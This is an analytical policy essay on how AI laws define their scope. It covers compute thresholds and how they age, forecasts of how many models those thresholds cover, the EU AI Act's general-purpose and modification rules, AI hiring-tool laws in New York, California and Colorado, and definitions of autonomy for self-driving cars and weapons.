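Even a perfect count of training operations would miss some sources of capability. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises work by Pistillo and Villalobos that identifies four: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of computation when the model answers. The Center for Data Innovation adds distillation and several ways of compressing a model. A better definition of what to count could fix only some of these omissions.

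| Source of capability | Rule that would cover it | What remains uncounted |
|---|---|---|
| Compressing or extending an existing model | Carry over the original model's training compute | Little, if the records follow the model |
| Distillation | Count the compute that generated the larger model's outputs, or cover distilled models by name | Under the first rule, the larger model's own training |
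| Computation at the time of use | None in current thresholds | All of it |
| Better algorithms and data | None, unless someone changes the limit | All of it |

Compression is the easiest case to handle. A developer can store a model's parameters as shorter numbers, or delete the least important ones, to get a smaller model that behaves much like the original. A rule that counts the original training run also covers the smaller model, because the smaller model came from that run. The same is true of "sparse upcycling", which turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts.

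A distilled model starts with its own parameters, so it doesn't inherit a compute total in this way. In the table of operations above, the larger model used 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to write a trillion tokens. If that model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Counting only the text generation therefore captures about 2% of the compute used to train the larger model and generate the text.

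A rule that added the larger model's whole total would cover too many models, because much of the text on the internet now comes from AI models and almost any new model has learned something from a frontier model's outputs. New York's original clause sensibly covered a model distilled from a frontier model only if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million. This limit would also have aged, but by exempting more distilled models as computing became cheaper.

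Computation at the time of use is harder to fit into a definition. A model can often do better on a difficult problem by reasoning for longer, or by making many attempts and picking the best. Ansari suggests that an ability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers directly may take only 10²⁴ in one that uses a lot of computation when answering. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and the saving surely depends on the task. Making many attempts helps most when the model can check which one is right.

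None of the EU, US and UK thresholds that Ansari reviews attaches a duty to this kind of computation. Basing a duty on a count of it would be difficult because the developer knows how much compute went into training but can't know how much each future customer will use on a question. A model that is harmless with little compute per question may also be dangerous with a lot. A regulator would probably do better to require the developer to test the model with ample compute per question before release, though that requirement would still apply only to models the law already covers.

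Ansari looks at other measures for this stage, such as monitoring use and requiring cloud providers to identify their customers. Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms already have some technical basis in commercial products. None would be adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself, and most are also weaker once people can run a model on their own hardware.

### Better methods and the models below the line

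The estimate from the previous section, that better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, shows how far the numbers may have aged already. If *d* is the doubling time in months, a model trained *t* months after a law fixed its limit is about as capable as an older one trained with

2^(*t*/*d*) times as much compute.

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, 28 months ago. If training efficiency doubles every nine months, it has risen about 8.6-fold since then, and a developer could now match a 2024 model of 10²⁵ FLOP with about 1.2 × 10²⁴, far below the Act's threshold. At the same rate, efficiency has risen nearly 19-fold since the American threshold was set in October 2023, so abilities that would then have taken 10²⁶ FLOP now take about 5 × 10²⁴. A model with those abilities would fall below the European threshold as well as the American ones.

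These figures depend heavily on the doubling time. If it is 14 months instead of nine, the factor since August 2024 is only 4, and if it is five months, the factor is almost 50. Estimates of this kind also mostly measure how well models predict text, which is a loose guide to whether they can help someone build a weapon. Some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, so small models gain less from them than the average suggests. The direction isn't in much doubt, though. Anthropic concedes in its proposal that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

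If a law is meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, this is drift by ageing, and correcting it means lowering the limit. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to consider better algorithms when it reviews the limit, but would allow the department only to raise it.

### Growing budgets and the models above the line

Meanwhile, developers keep spending more compute, which pushes more models above a fixed line. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many. Their main data came from the research group Epoch AI, which keeps a database of notable models and their estimated training compute. They built the forecast in four steps:

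1. They estimated how fast the total compute used for AI would grow. Spending on training had grown 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, while a separate forecast expected growth of 3.4-fold for all AI computing. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, which comes to about 4.1-fold.
2. They assumed that 40% of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to running models and to research.
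3. They assumed that the largest model of each year would use between 5% and 50% of that year's training compute, roughly its historical range.
4. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In the past, about 90% had gone to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and about 9% to those in the next factor of ten.

They then ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives the median number of models above each limit and the range that contained 90% of the results.

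| Limit (FLOP) | End of 2024 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10²⁵ | 23 (18–27) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10²⁶ | 0 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10²⁷ | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

The number of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is projected to grow by more each year, with a median estimate of 22 new models in 2025 and 48 in 2028. Its percentage growth slows, so the increase isn't exponential.

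Kumar and Manning checked their method by applying it to 2020 through 2023, and every observed count fell within the 90% range. This is limited evidence, because they had fitted the method to data from those same years and some of the ranges were wide. The early counts from after 2023 are a better test. The method gave 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP for the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had found 24. By April 2025 there were about 30, six of them from the previous two months. If three more had appeared each month since then, there would be about 90 by now, a little above the method's median forecast for the end of 2026 but well inside its range.

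There is less evidence for the 10²⁶ limit. The Center for Data Innovation names Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model above it, and Kumar and Manning counted two by April. Epoch AI has projected about 30 notable models above the limit by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its 2027 figure is close to Kumar and Manning's median of 24 if "by 2027" means the start of the year. The two forecasts draw on much of the same data, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Both also depend on outsiders' estimates of training compute for companies that don't publish it.

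These are counts of models, and the number that a law covers could be higher or lower. Some models are available only in other countries, and a developer that releases five large models is still one company to regulate. But Epoch AI's database includes only models that are well known, expensive, widely used or otherwise notable, so Kumar and Manning treat their medians as closer to a lower bound. Companies that modify existing models could also add to the total.

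The picture is different if the line moves with the largest model. Kumar and Manning forecast that a median of 14 to 16 new models a year, from 2025 to 2028, will be within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. A simplified version of their method shows why the number barely changes. Let *s* be the share of the year's training compute that goes to the largest model. Models within a factor of ten of it use 90% of the compute. If their sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average one is about 0.39 times as large as the largest, so

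number of models ≈ 0.9 / (0.39 × *s*) ≈ 2.3 / *s*.

When *s* is 16%, near the middle of the assumed range, about 14 models are within a factor of ten of the largest run. Total training compute does not appear in the formula, so it can grow a thousandfold without changing that count. The count does depend on how concentrated the industry is. If the largest run took only 5% of all training compute, the count would be about 46. The stable median therefore depends on an assumption about competition. The 90% range for a single year runs from 6 or 7 to as many as 35.

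A fixed compute threshold covers more models over time, and whether that is a fault depends on the threshold's purpose. The Center for Data Innovation complains that lawmakers meant to cover a handful of systems and are on course to cover a couple of hundred. That is drift if the threshold is meant to single out the most advanced developers. But a couple of hundred may be the right number if the aim is to cover every model above a certain level of danger, because a model doesn't become safer when a rival trains a bigger one. Kumar and Manning make a similar point about choosing between fixed and moving thresholds.

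One kind of ageing takes models out of a fixed limit's coverage and the other brings more in, but the two don't cancel out because they affect different models. The limit can end up covering an inefficient model that took a lot of compute to train while missing a more capable one that took less. Raising the limit would exempt the first model and still miss the second, while lowering it enough to cover the second would also cover many harmless models.

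### Whether to rely on compute

In a 2024 paper on compute thresholds, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend using training compute as a first filter because it tends to rise with a model's capabilities and potential risks, and is easier to measure than other ingredients such as data. They would use other methods to decide what safeguards each model needs. Bommasani and colleagues also suggest using compute as a first filter.

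Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, thinks compute thresholds are shortsighted. In Ansari's summary of her argument, the relationship between compute and risk isn't stable, and more compute doesn't always mean more risk. Thresholds also leave out what people do with a model after training. Ansari accepts much of this criticism but still considers compute a useful first screen.

The disagreement is partly about what happens after the initial screen. It is acceptable for a compute threshold to flag many harmless models if the next step takes little effort and clears them, but not to miss dangerous ones, because nobody looks at those again. Hooker's objections are therefore most serious where they concern capable models below the threshold, since a second stage never reviews them.

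The filter defence also fits some laws better than others. It suits the EU's approach fairly well, since a developer above 10²⁵ can argue that its model isn't among the most capable. SB 53 has no comparable step. It treats every model above 10²⁶ as a frontier model, and its only further test is the developer's revenue, which doesn't measure danger. Someone who accepts Heim and Koessler's argument could reasonably think that SB 53 relies too heavily on the compute threshold.

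In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quoted part of a response by David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who asked whether the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP was still the frontier. He allowed that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On November 30, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that large laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, which would give the large ones an advantage. The report put leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

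Advocates of stricter regulation criticized the same draft as too weak. Hashim (*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026) objected that it let the outside evaluators of AI companies certify themselves and made it hard for the government to block a dangerous model. A low compute limit would do little about either problem, since it only determines which companies the rules apply to.

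Sacks is right that 10²⁵ FLOP no longer marks the frontier. Kumar and Manning's median forecast has about three times as many models above 10²⁵ as above 10²⁶ at the end of this year. At the prices used earlier for New York's cost floor, a 10²⁵ training run costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. A 10²⁵ threshold based on compute alone would indeed catch companies that nobody thinks of as frontier laboratories, and more of them each year.

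But under Anthropic's June framework, a developer had to meet the compute threshold and also have more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Few start-ups come close to either amount. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, describing the draft as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. If the draft kept the financial tests, they would protect most small developers from the costs Sacks describes, at least until those developers grew very large or inflation eroded the amounts. Anthropic would be covered at either 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, so it has little to lose from the lower threshold and might gain from putting the same duties on more of its competitors.

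The case for 10²⁵ FLOP is also stronger than its distance from the leading models suggests. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every nine months, a model trained today with 10²⁵ FLOP is about as capable as one trained with 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in August 2024, an amount almost no model had used by then. The 10²⁵ threshold is too low if Congress wants to regulate only the few leading companies, but even it may now be too high to cover the abilities that worried the Biden administration when it chose 10²⁶ in 2023.

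## "General-purpose" and "automated decision": categories defined by what a system does

Lawmakers can describe what concerns them directly, such as a model's ability to do many kinds of work or a program's influence over who gets a job, instead of counting compute. Such a definition still works when training becomes cheaper, but someone has to decide how many kinds of work are enough and how much influence counts. The European Commission has published guidelines on this for general-purpose models in the EU, while employers in New York City mostly decide for themselves how much influence counts for hiring software.

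### The EU's definition, phrase by phrase

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it planned to regulate each system according to its intended purpose. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues describe how ChatGPT upset that plan in late 2022, because such tools have many shifting purposes. EU lawmakers eventually settled on tiers of duties. Developers of all general-purpose models must, for example, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and developers of the most advanced models have further duties.

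Under the Act, a general-purpose model "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into a variety of other products. A model can qualify however it was trained. The definition mentions self-supervision on large amounts of data, in which a model learns by predicting hidden parts of the data, but only as an example.

"Significant generality" is vague in the same way as "heap". A model that only plays chess clearly lacks it and a leading chatbot clearly has it, but if a developer taught the chess model one new skill at a time, nobody could say which skill made it significantly general.

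"A wide range of distinct tasks" has the same problem, and there is also no agreed way to count tasks. Translating from French and translating from German could be one task or two. The EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) gave the example of a model trained only on code, which could probably fall outside the definition on the grounds that coding was a narrow set of tasks. But a programmer might write both payroll software and a video game, which could count as distinct tasks. The final guidelines omit this example and add a footnote saying that "text" includes code.

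Adams notes that the Commission has not explained "competently" either. The guidelines give the example of a sound-effects model that can produce speech but can't keep it consistent over a brief conversation, which suggests that doing a task badly doesn't count. The requirement that a model can form part of other products excludes few models, since developers could build almost any model into several products.

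The Act also exempts models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Models that a company uses internally but never sells are harder to classify. The Commission treats such a model as on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. If a developer uses an unreleased model to write some of the code for its public chatbot, whether the model meets that test depends on what "essential" means. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are outside the Act.

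### A number for "general-purpose"

The European Commission tried to make the definition easier to apply in July 2025. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or can turn text into images or video. The Commission put language first because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

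The figure of 10²³ comes indirectly from one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles. Under that recital, a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on "a large amount of data" using self-supervision at scale. The recital doesn't define "large." Training a billion-parameter model on about 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²³ FLOP, by the usual estimate of 6 operations per parameter per token.

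The April draft had set the figure at 10²², which the same model would reach after 1.7 trillion tokens. The Commission explained that it had based that number partly on models that academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research, and that these did not represent the models the Act should cover. The correction is reasonable, but it raised the threshold tenfold in three months without any change in the Act or the technology. The new threshold also fits the recital imperfectly. One of the eight models in the Commission's final sample has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, yet its total of 7.5 × 10²² FLOP is below the new threshold.

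The 10²³ FLOP threshold is only a guide. In exceptional cases, a model above it is not general-purpose because it can do only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission's examples are models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech, sharpen images, forecast the weather or compose songs. A model below the threshold is general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. This keeps the definition from becoming outdated as training methods improve, because it already covers small models that become general. However, the threshold doesn't identify these models, so their developers have to recognize that the definition covers them and may be reluctant to do so.

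The examples are also mostly easy cases. They would not help much in classifying a model that was trained only on medical texts and can suggest diagnoses, write to patients and summarize research, but can do little else. Most developers can use the number in the guidelines, but those whose models are hardest to classify still have to interpret the vague phrase.

The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines' reading of the Act, and it can revise them much more easily than lawmakers can amend the Act. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave 10²³ as the current figure on July 30. Three days later the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. On August 24 its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests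 for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### The one-third rule

A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This fraction is a proxy for the broader test of whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The new provider has to document only its own changes, including the new training data.

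Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Another company can use up to 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify it without becoming a provider. If a third company then modifies the result, whether that company becomes a provider depends on what counts as the "original model".

| Step | Compute used (FLOP) | Share of the compute in the model being modified | All modifications as a share of the first model |
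|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First model | 3.00 × 10²⁴ | | |
| First modification | 0.99 × 10²⁴ | 33% | 33% |
| Second modification | 1.31 × 10²⁴ | 33% | 77% |

If "original" means the model that each company started from, neither company's modification uses more than a third of the original's compute, although together they have added 77% to the first model's compute. If it means the first model in the chain, the second modification uses 44% of the original's compute, and the company that made it becomes a provider. That company could have avoided this by using only 0.99 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the two modifications would still have added 66%. The guidelines don't specify which comparison to use, or whether to add successive modifications together.

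On the more lenient reading, *k* modifications of just under a third each can multiply the total compute by almost (4/3)*ᵏ*. After five, the model could have about 4.2 times the original's compute without anyone becoming the provider of a modified version. The same problem arises when each new release is compared only with the last. Adding up all the compute used since the last version that a provider documented would fix it, because the second modification in the table would then pass the limit. The Commission could also apply its underlying test of significant change, since the fraction is only a guide, but someone would first have to notice the series of modifications.

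The April draft was much stricter. It set the limit for modifying any ordinary general-purpose model at a third of the legal threshold, or about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, instead of a third of the original model's compute. For the model in the table, the final limit is more than 300 times higher. The Commission made the change on the grounds that adding the same amount of new data to a larger model takes more compute, so a fixed limit would treat larger models more harshly.

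The draft also covered a company whose changes took a model's total training compute past the systemic-risk line of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the final guidelines have no such rule. Suppose a company adds 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴. This brings the total to 1.05 × 10²⁵, but the addition is only 31% of the original compute, so the company doesn't become a provider under the one-third guide. The first developer's model never reached the systemic-risk line.

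If a company can't find out or estimate the original compute, it must use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For the model in the table, this would reduce the company's limit from 1 × 10²⁴ to about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, so a developer that keeps its compute secret can leave its customers with a much lower limit.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high limit as a way to let most businesses build on existing models without excessive burden. The limit probably does that, but a company can use a tiny fraction of the original compute to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and that change may matter far more than a large amount of extra training on legal documents.

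### Where a model ends and a system begins

The one-third rule applies only to changes to a model. The Act has separate rules for AI systems, which are products that contain models, and many of those rules depend on the product's purpose. A company that further trains the model behind its chatbot has modified the model. If it gets the same behaviour by adding written instructions before each user's message, it has arguably changed only the system, so the one-third rule would not apply.

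Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents for definitions of "AI model" and "AI system". They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", many of which described a model only as part of a system. They propose that, for today's neural networks, a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and a system consists of the model plus other components, such as an interface that handles inputs and outputs. Under this definition, a filter that blocks dangerous answers would normally be part of the system, so a company could remove it without changing the model.

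Sun and colleagues describe cases in which the boundary affected who was responsible. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a companion app, of producing obscene material. It held them responsible instead of the developer of the underlying model because parts of their own system had elicited the material. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over the personal data OpenAI had used to train its model. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures for users, but these didn't change the model, which may still have contained the data.

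Companies can also use the distinction to defend themselves. Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition system from as many as three billion images, argued that its algorithm was a neutral model separate from its database. The company kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute that mainly to differences in privacy law, so the case is weak evidence that the definition affected the outcome.

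Their proposal would make the boundary clearer, but it would not show who is best placed to prevent harm. Lenhart cites Boine and Rolnick's example of a teacher who uses a language model to evaluate students. The teacher or the school might become the provider of a "high-risk" system, with duties to manage risks and keep technical documents, although the developer knows far more about how the model works.

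A system's category can also depend on how its provider describes it. According to Mayer Brown, the Commission's draft guidance from May 2026 classes a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses. A provider could therefore reduce its duties by adding a sentence to its instructions that excludes those uses, regardless of how customers use the system.

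### New York's hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software used to "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor check it every year for racial and gender bias, and must publish the results and notify applicants. The city council passed the law in late 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection then held two rounds of public comment on how to apply it and twice postponed the start, which came in July 2023.

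The department's final rule defined the phrase much more narrowly than its ordinary meaning. A tool is covered only if the employer relies solely on its score, ranking or similar output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other evidence. An earlier draft also covered tools whose output employers used to modify such conclusions.

Suppose an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight in its decisions, an interview 35% and a work sample 25%. The score has the most weight, so the law applies. If the employer combines the interview and the work sample into a "human assessment" with 60% of the weight, the score no longer has the most weight and the law arguably doesn't apply, even though the employer ranks every applicant as before. Two employers can also use the same software in slightly different ways and have different duties.

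*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that in late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the audits that the law requires, spending up to 30 minutes on each site, as a determined applicant might. After the researchers checked the results and wrote to the employers, they had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

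These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such software, might use it in a way the rule excludes, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have hidden the report somewhere the students didn't look. It might also have completed an audit and decided not to publish it. The researchers call a missing audit "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell whether the employer is ignoring the law or isn't covered by it. The share of covered employers that published an audit could range from about 5%, if the law covered all 267 employers with jobs in the city, to 100%, if it covered only the 14 that published one. Even that range isn't certain, because a cautious employer may publish an audit that the law doesn't require.

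The replies suggest the narrow definition mattered. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered. Another said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent lower-paid work.

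Employers also had reasons to keep bad results private. The audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate may indicate discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below four-fifths. But in interviews for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), several auditors described clients who had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Local Law 144 doesn't require a tool to pass, but an employer with a poor result could reasonably fear a discrimination lawsuit more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day.

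By early November 2024, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, could find only 116 public audits under the law. A year later, the State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement and called it "ineffective", criticizing both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Non-compliance therefore probably explains some of the silence the students met, though the audit can't show how much.

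### Narrower definitions in California and Colorado

California's privacy agency narrowed its definition of "automated decisionmaking technology" before its rules took effect. The 2024 draft included tools that "substantially facilitate" a human decision, meaning that their output was a key factor in it. The final version, adopted in 2025, covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business is outside the rules if someone who knows how to interpret the output reviews it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

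Colorado's 2024 AI law covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending. A system met that test if it assisted in the decision and was capable of altering the outcome. In 2026 the legislature replaced the law with a narrower one that covers automated decision-making technology whose output materially influences such a decision. A tool that almost never changes the result could therefore meet the old test but not the new one.

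Suppose an employer's software scores every applicant. The score counts for 40% of the decision and a recruiter's own assessment for 60%. The recruiter understands the score, reads each file and can reject the software's advice.

| Text | Main question | Is the tool covered? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, final rule | Is the score the only, heaviest or overriding factor? | No |
| California, 2024 draft | Is the score a key factor? | Probably |
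| California, final rules | Does the technology replace human judgement? | No |
| Colorado, 2024 law | Could the score alter the outcome? | Yes |
| Colorado, 2026 law | Does the score materially influence the decision? | Probably |
| EU, draft guidance of May 2026 | Does the software evaluate or recommend, or only prepare information? | Probably |

There are good reasons to narrow such definitions. Almost every large employer uses software that assists decisions, and a definition that covered all of it would require audits of simple search filters. California's agency expected its changes to cut the first-year cost to businesses of its automated-decision rules from $834 million to $143 million, and to exempt about 90% of the businesses originally covered. Broad duties can also push employers back towards human reviewers, whose biases nobody audits. A lawyer can also apply New York's three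 tests more easily than the phrase "substantially assist".

But the narrower versions exclude the way employers most often use these tools. *Null Compliance* found no vendor that appeared to sell software for completely replacing human discretion, so the New York law's effect depended almost entirely on what "substantially assist" meant. California's definition replaces one vague term with another. Spending ten minutes on a file counts as review and spending one second doesn't, but the rules don't define where between the two review begins.

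New York's law was meant to help applicants learn about and avoid biased tools. Applicants have the same reason to want to know about bias in a score that counts for 40% of a decision whether or not another factor counts for more, so the department's rule looks like drift by reinterpretation. California's change is easier to defend because the agency rewrote a draft openly and estimated what businesses would save, though it gave up protection for many people for those savings.

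The clarity of New York's definition also mainly helps employers, because only they know how much weight they give a score. The EU's AI Act is better in one respect, because a provider that claims an exemption for a system with a high-risk use, for example because it only does preparatory work, must register the system in a database. A regulator who doubts the claim can then at least find it, whereas an employer in New York that decides its software is exempt doesn't have to tell anyone.

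## "Autonomy": one word for several quantities

Rules on hiring software depend on how much a program contributes to a person's decision. Rules on autonomy depend on how much a person still contributes to what a machine does, and there are at least four ways to measure that:

1. How long the system works without help.
2. Which of its actions need someone's approval.
3. How wide its permissions are, such as whether it can use the internet or spend money.
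4. Whether a person could step in before an action does harm.

Suppose a company runs two AI agents, programs that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. The first spends thirty hours rewriting software on a sealed computer, and an engineer reads the result before anyone uses it. The second pays suppliers' invoices in two seconds each, needs no approval below $50,000, and makes payments the bank can't reverse. A threshold of eight hours' unaided work covers only the first agent, while a threshold based on irreversible actions without approval covers only the second.

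A drafter who writes only "highly autonomous" therefore leaves whoever applies the rule to choose the scale, and that choice determines whether a system qualifies. The drafter can prevent this by naming the scale, but must still set a level on it.

The first scale depends largely on what a model can do, but a customer can change the second and third with a setting. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's tests and safeguards, gives an example. OpenAI first offered its coding agent, Codex, in the cloud with no network access. Users asked for more freedom, and the company now lets them choose, for each project, which websites the agent may visit. Tests done before release can't establish how much freedom users will later give the model.

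### Self-driving cars

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, which many regulators have adopted.

| Level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or briefly assists | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road throughout |
| 3 | Drives under set conditions | Take over when the system asks |
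| 4 | Drives under set conditions and can stop safely by itself | Nothing, while those conditions hold |
| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | Nothing |

SAE's driving automation levels rank how much the person has to do, not how well or how far the car drives. A driverless shuttle that circles one car park is Level 4, while a car that crosses a continent with its owner watching the road is Level 2. SAE bases the level on what the manufacturer designed the feature to do. It advises against the word "autonomous" because people use it to mean different things.

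In December 2016 Uber began offering rides in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos, with an employee behind the wheel. California required a permit to test autonomous vehicles, and Uber didn't have one. State law defined autonomous technology as able to drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". Anthony Levandowski, who ran the project, argued that Uber's cars still needed monitoring, so they were no more autonomous than a Tesla using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system.

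The Department of Motor Vehicles insisted that Uber needed a permit even with a person ready to take over. A week after the rides began, it revoked the registrations of sixteen cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona. Uber took "capability" to mean what the technology can safely do today, while the department took it to mean what the designers are building it to do. The department's reading served the law's purpose better, because a law on testing is meant to cover systems that still need watching. On Uber's reading, hardly any of the twenty companies that already had permits would have needed one.

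A person in the driver's seat may also fail to intervene in time. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and that the employee at the wheel had been looking at a phone.

Tesla has relied on the same distinction with more success. It classes its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software as Level 2 because the owner must keep watching the road. In 2020 it told California that it expected the final release of its city-driving feature to remain at Level 2. The state's autonomous-vehicle rules don't apply to Level 2, so owners can use the software without a testing permit. Tesla also doesn't have to report how often owners take over from the software, although permit holders must report this for their test cars.

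Tesla still has to obey other laws. In December 2023 it recalled about two million cars because Autopilot did too little to check that drivers were paying attention. Two years later California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" had misled buyers, and threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars. The department dropped the threat in February 2026, after Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing there. The dispute changed what Tesla called its software, but the software remained at Level 2. Meanwhile, Tesla had begun carrying some taxi passengers in Austin, Texas, with no employee in the car.

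Classifying cars by the driver's duty is useful because it makes clear to owners that they are responsible for watching the road. But as the software improves, owners have less reason to watch. Their supervision could gradually decline while the car remains at Level 2, which would be drift by ageing. A regulator could detect this by measuring how often owners look away and how quickly they take back control.

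### Weapons

The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. By this definition, a drone that circles an area and attacks anything resembling a tank is autonomous, even if it flies for only ten minutes and an operator could call it off. A missile that chases an aircraft chosen by the pilot who fired it is only semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance.

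The definition is clearer than "highly autonomous" because it names the decisions that matter, but it still has borderline cases. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a specific group of targets that an operator has selected. If that group grows from the tanks in one column to all the tanks in a valley or a province, at some point the operator has selected an area and left the weapon to find the targets.

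The directive allows autonomous weapons, but senior officials must review most of them before development and again before use. Some defensive systems are exempt from this review, such as those that protect a crewed ship from incoming missiles while an operator supervises. The operator may have only seconds to override such a system, so it can be highly autonomous on the fourth scale despite the supervision.

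Every weapon under the directive must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase doesn't specify who must judge, when, or in how much detail. A commander who approves each strike exercises judgment, but so, arguably, does one who releases a swarm of drones over a valley and lets it choose targets for several days. In 2018 the US government told a United Nations meeting that "appropriate" was a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every situation. It added that human judgment doesn't require manual control of the weapon.

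That flexibility is useful in a policy that covers both ship defences and drones, but it makes the policy a weak basis for a promise to outsiders. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over such a promise. Anthropic, which supplied Claude to the military, wanted its contracts to prohibit mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose.

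Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate the selection and engagement of targets. He accepted that they might one day be critical to national defence but wrote that current models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department didn't want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". He also said the department would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

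The two sides may have been ruling out different weapons. A commander who launches a drone that picks its own targets has been involved, so the drone arguably doesn't operate "without human involvement". Under Amodei's description, however, it is fully autonomous if no person takes part in choosing or attacking the target, and it is also autonomous under the directive. Amodei's wording also has a gap, since an operator who approves a target every few seconds without checking is still in the loop.

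"Any lawful purpose" would have ruled out little, because no American statute bans autonomous weapons in general. The main restriction is the directive, which the department can rewrite.

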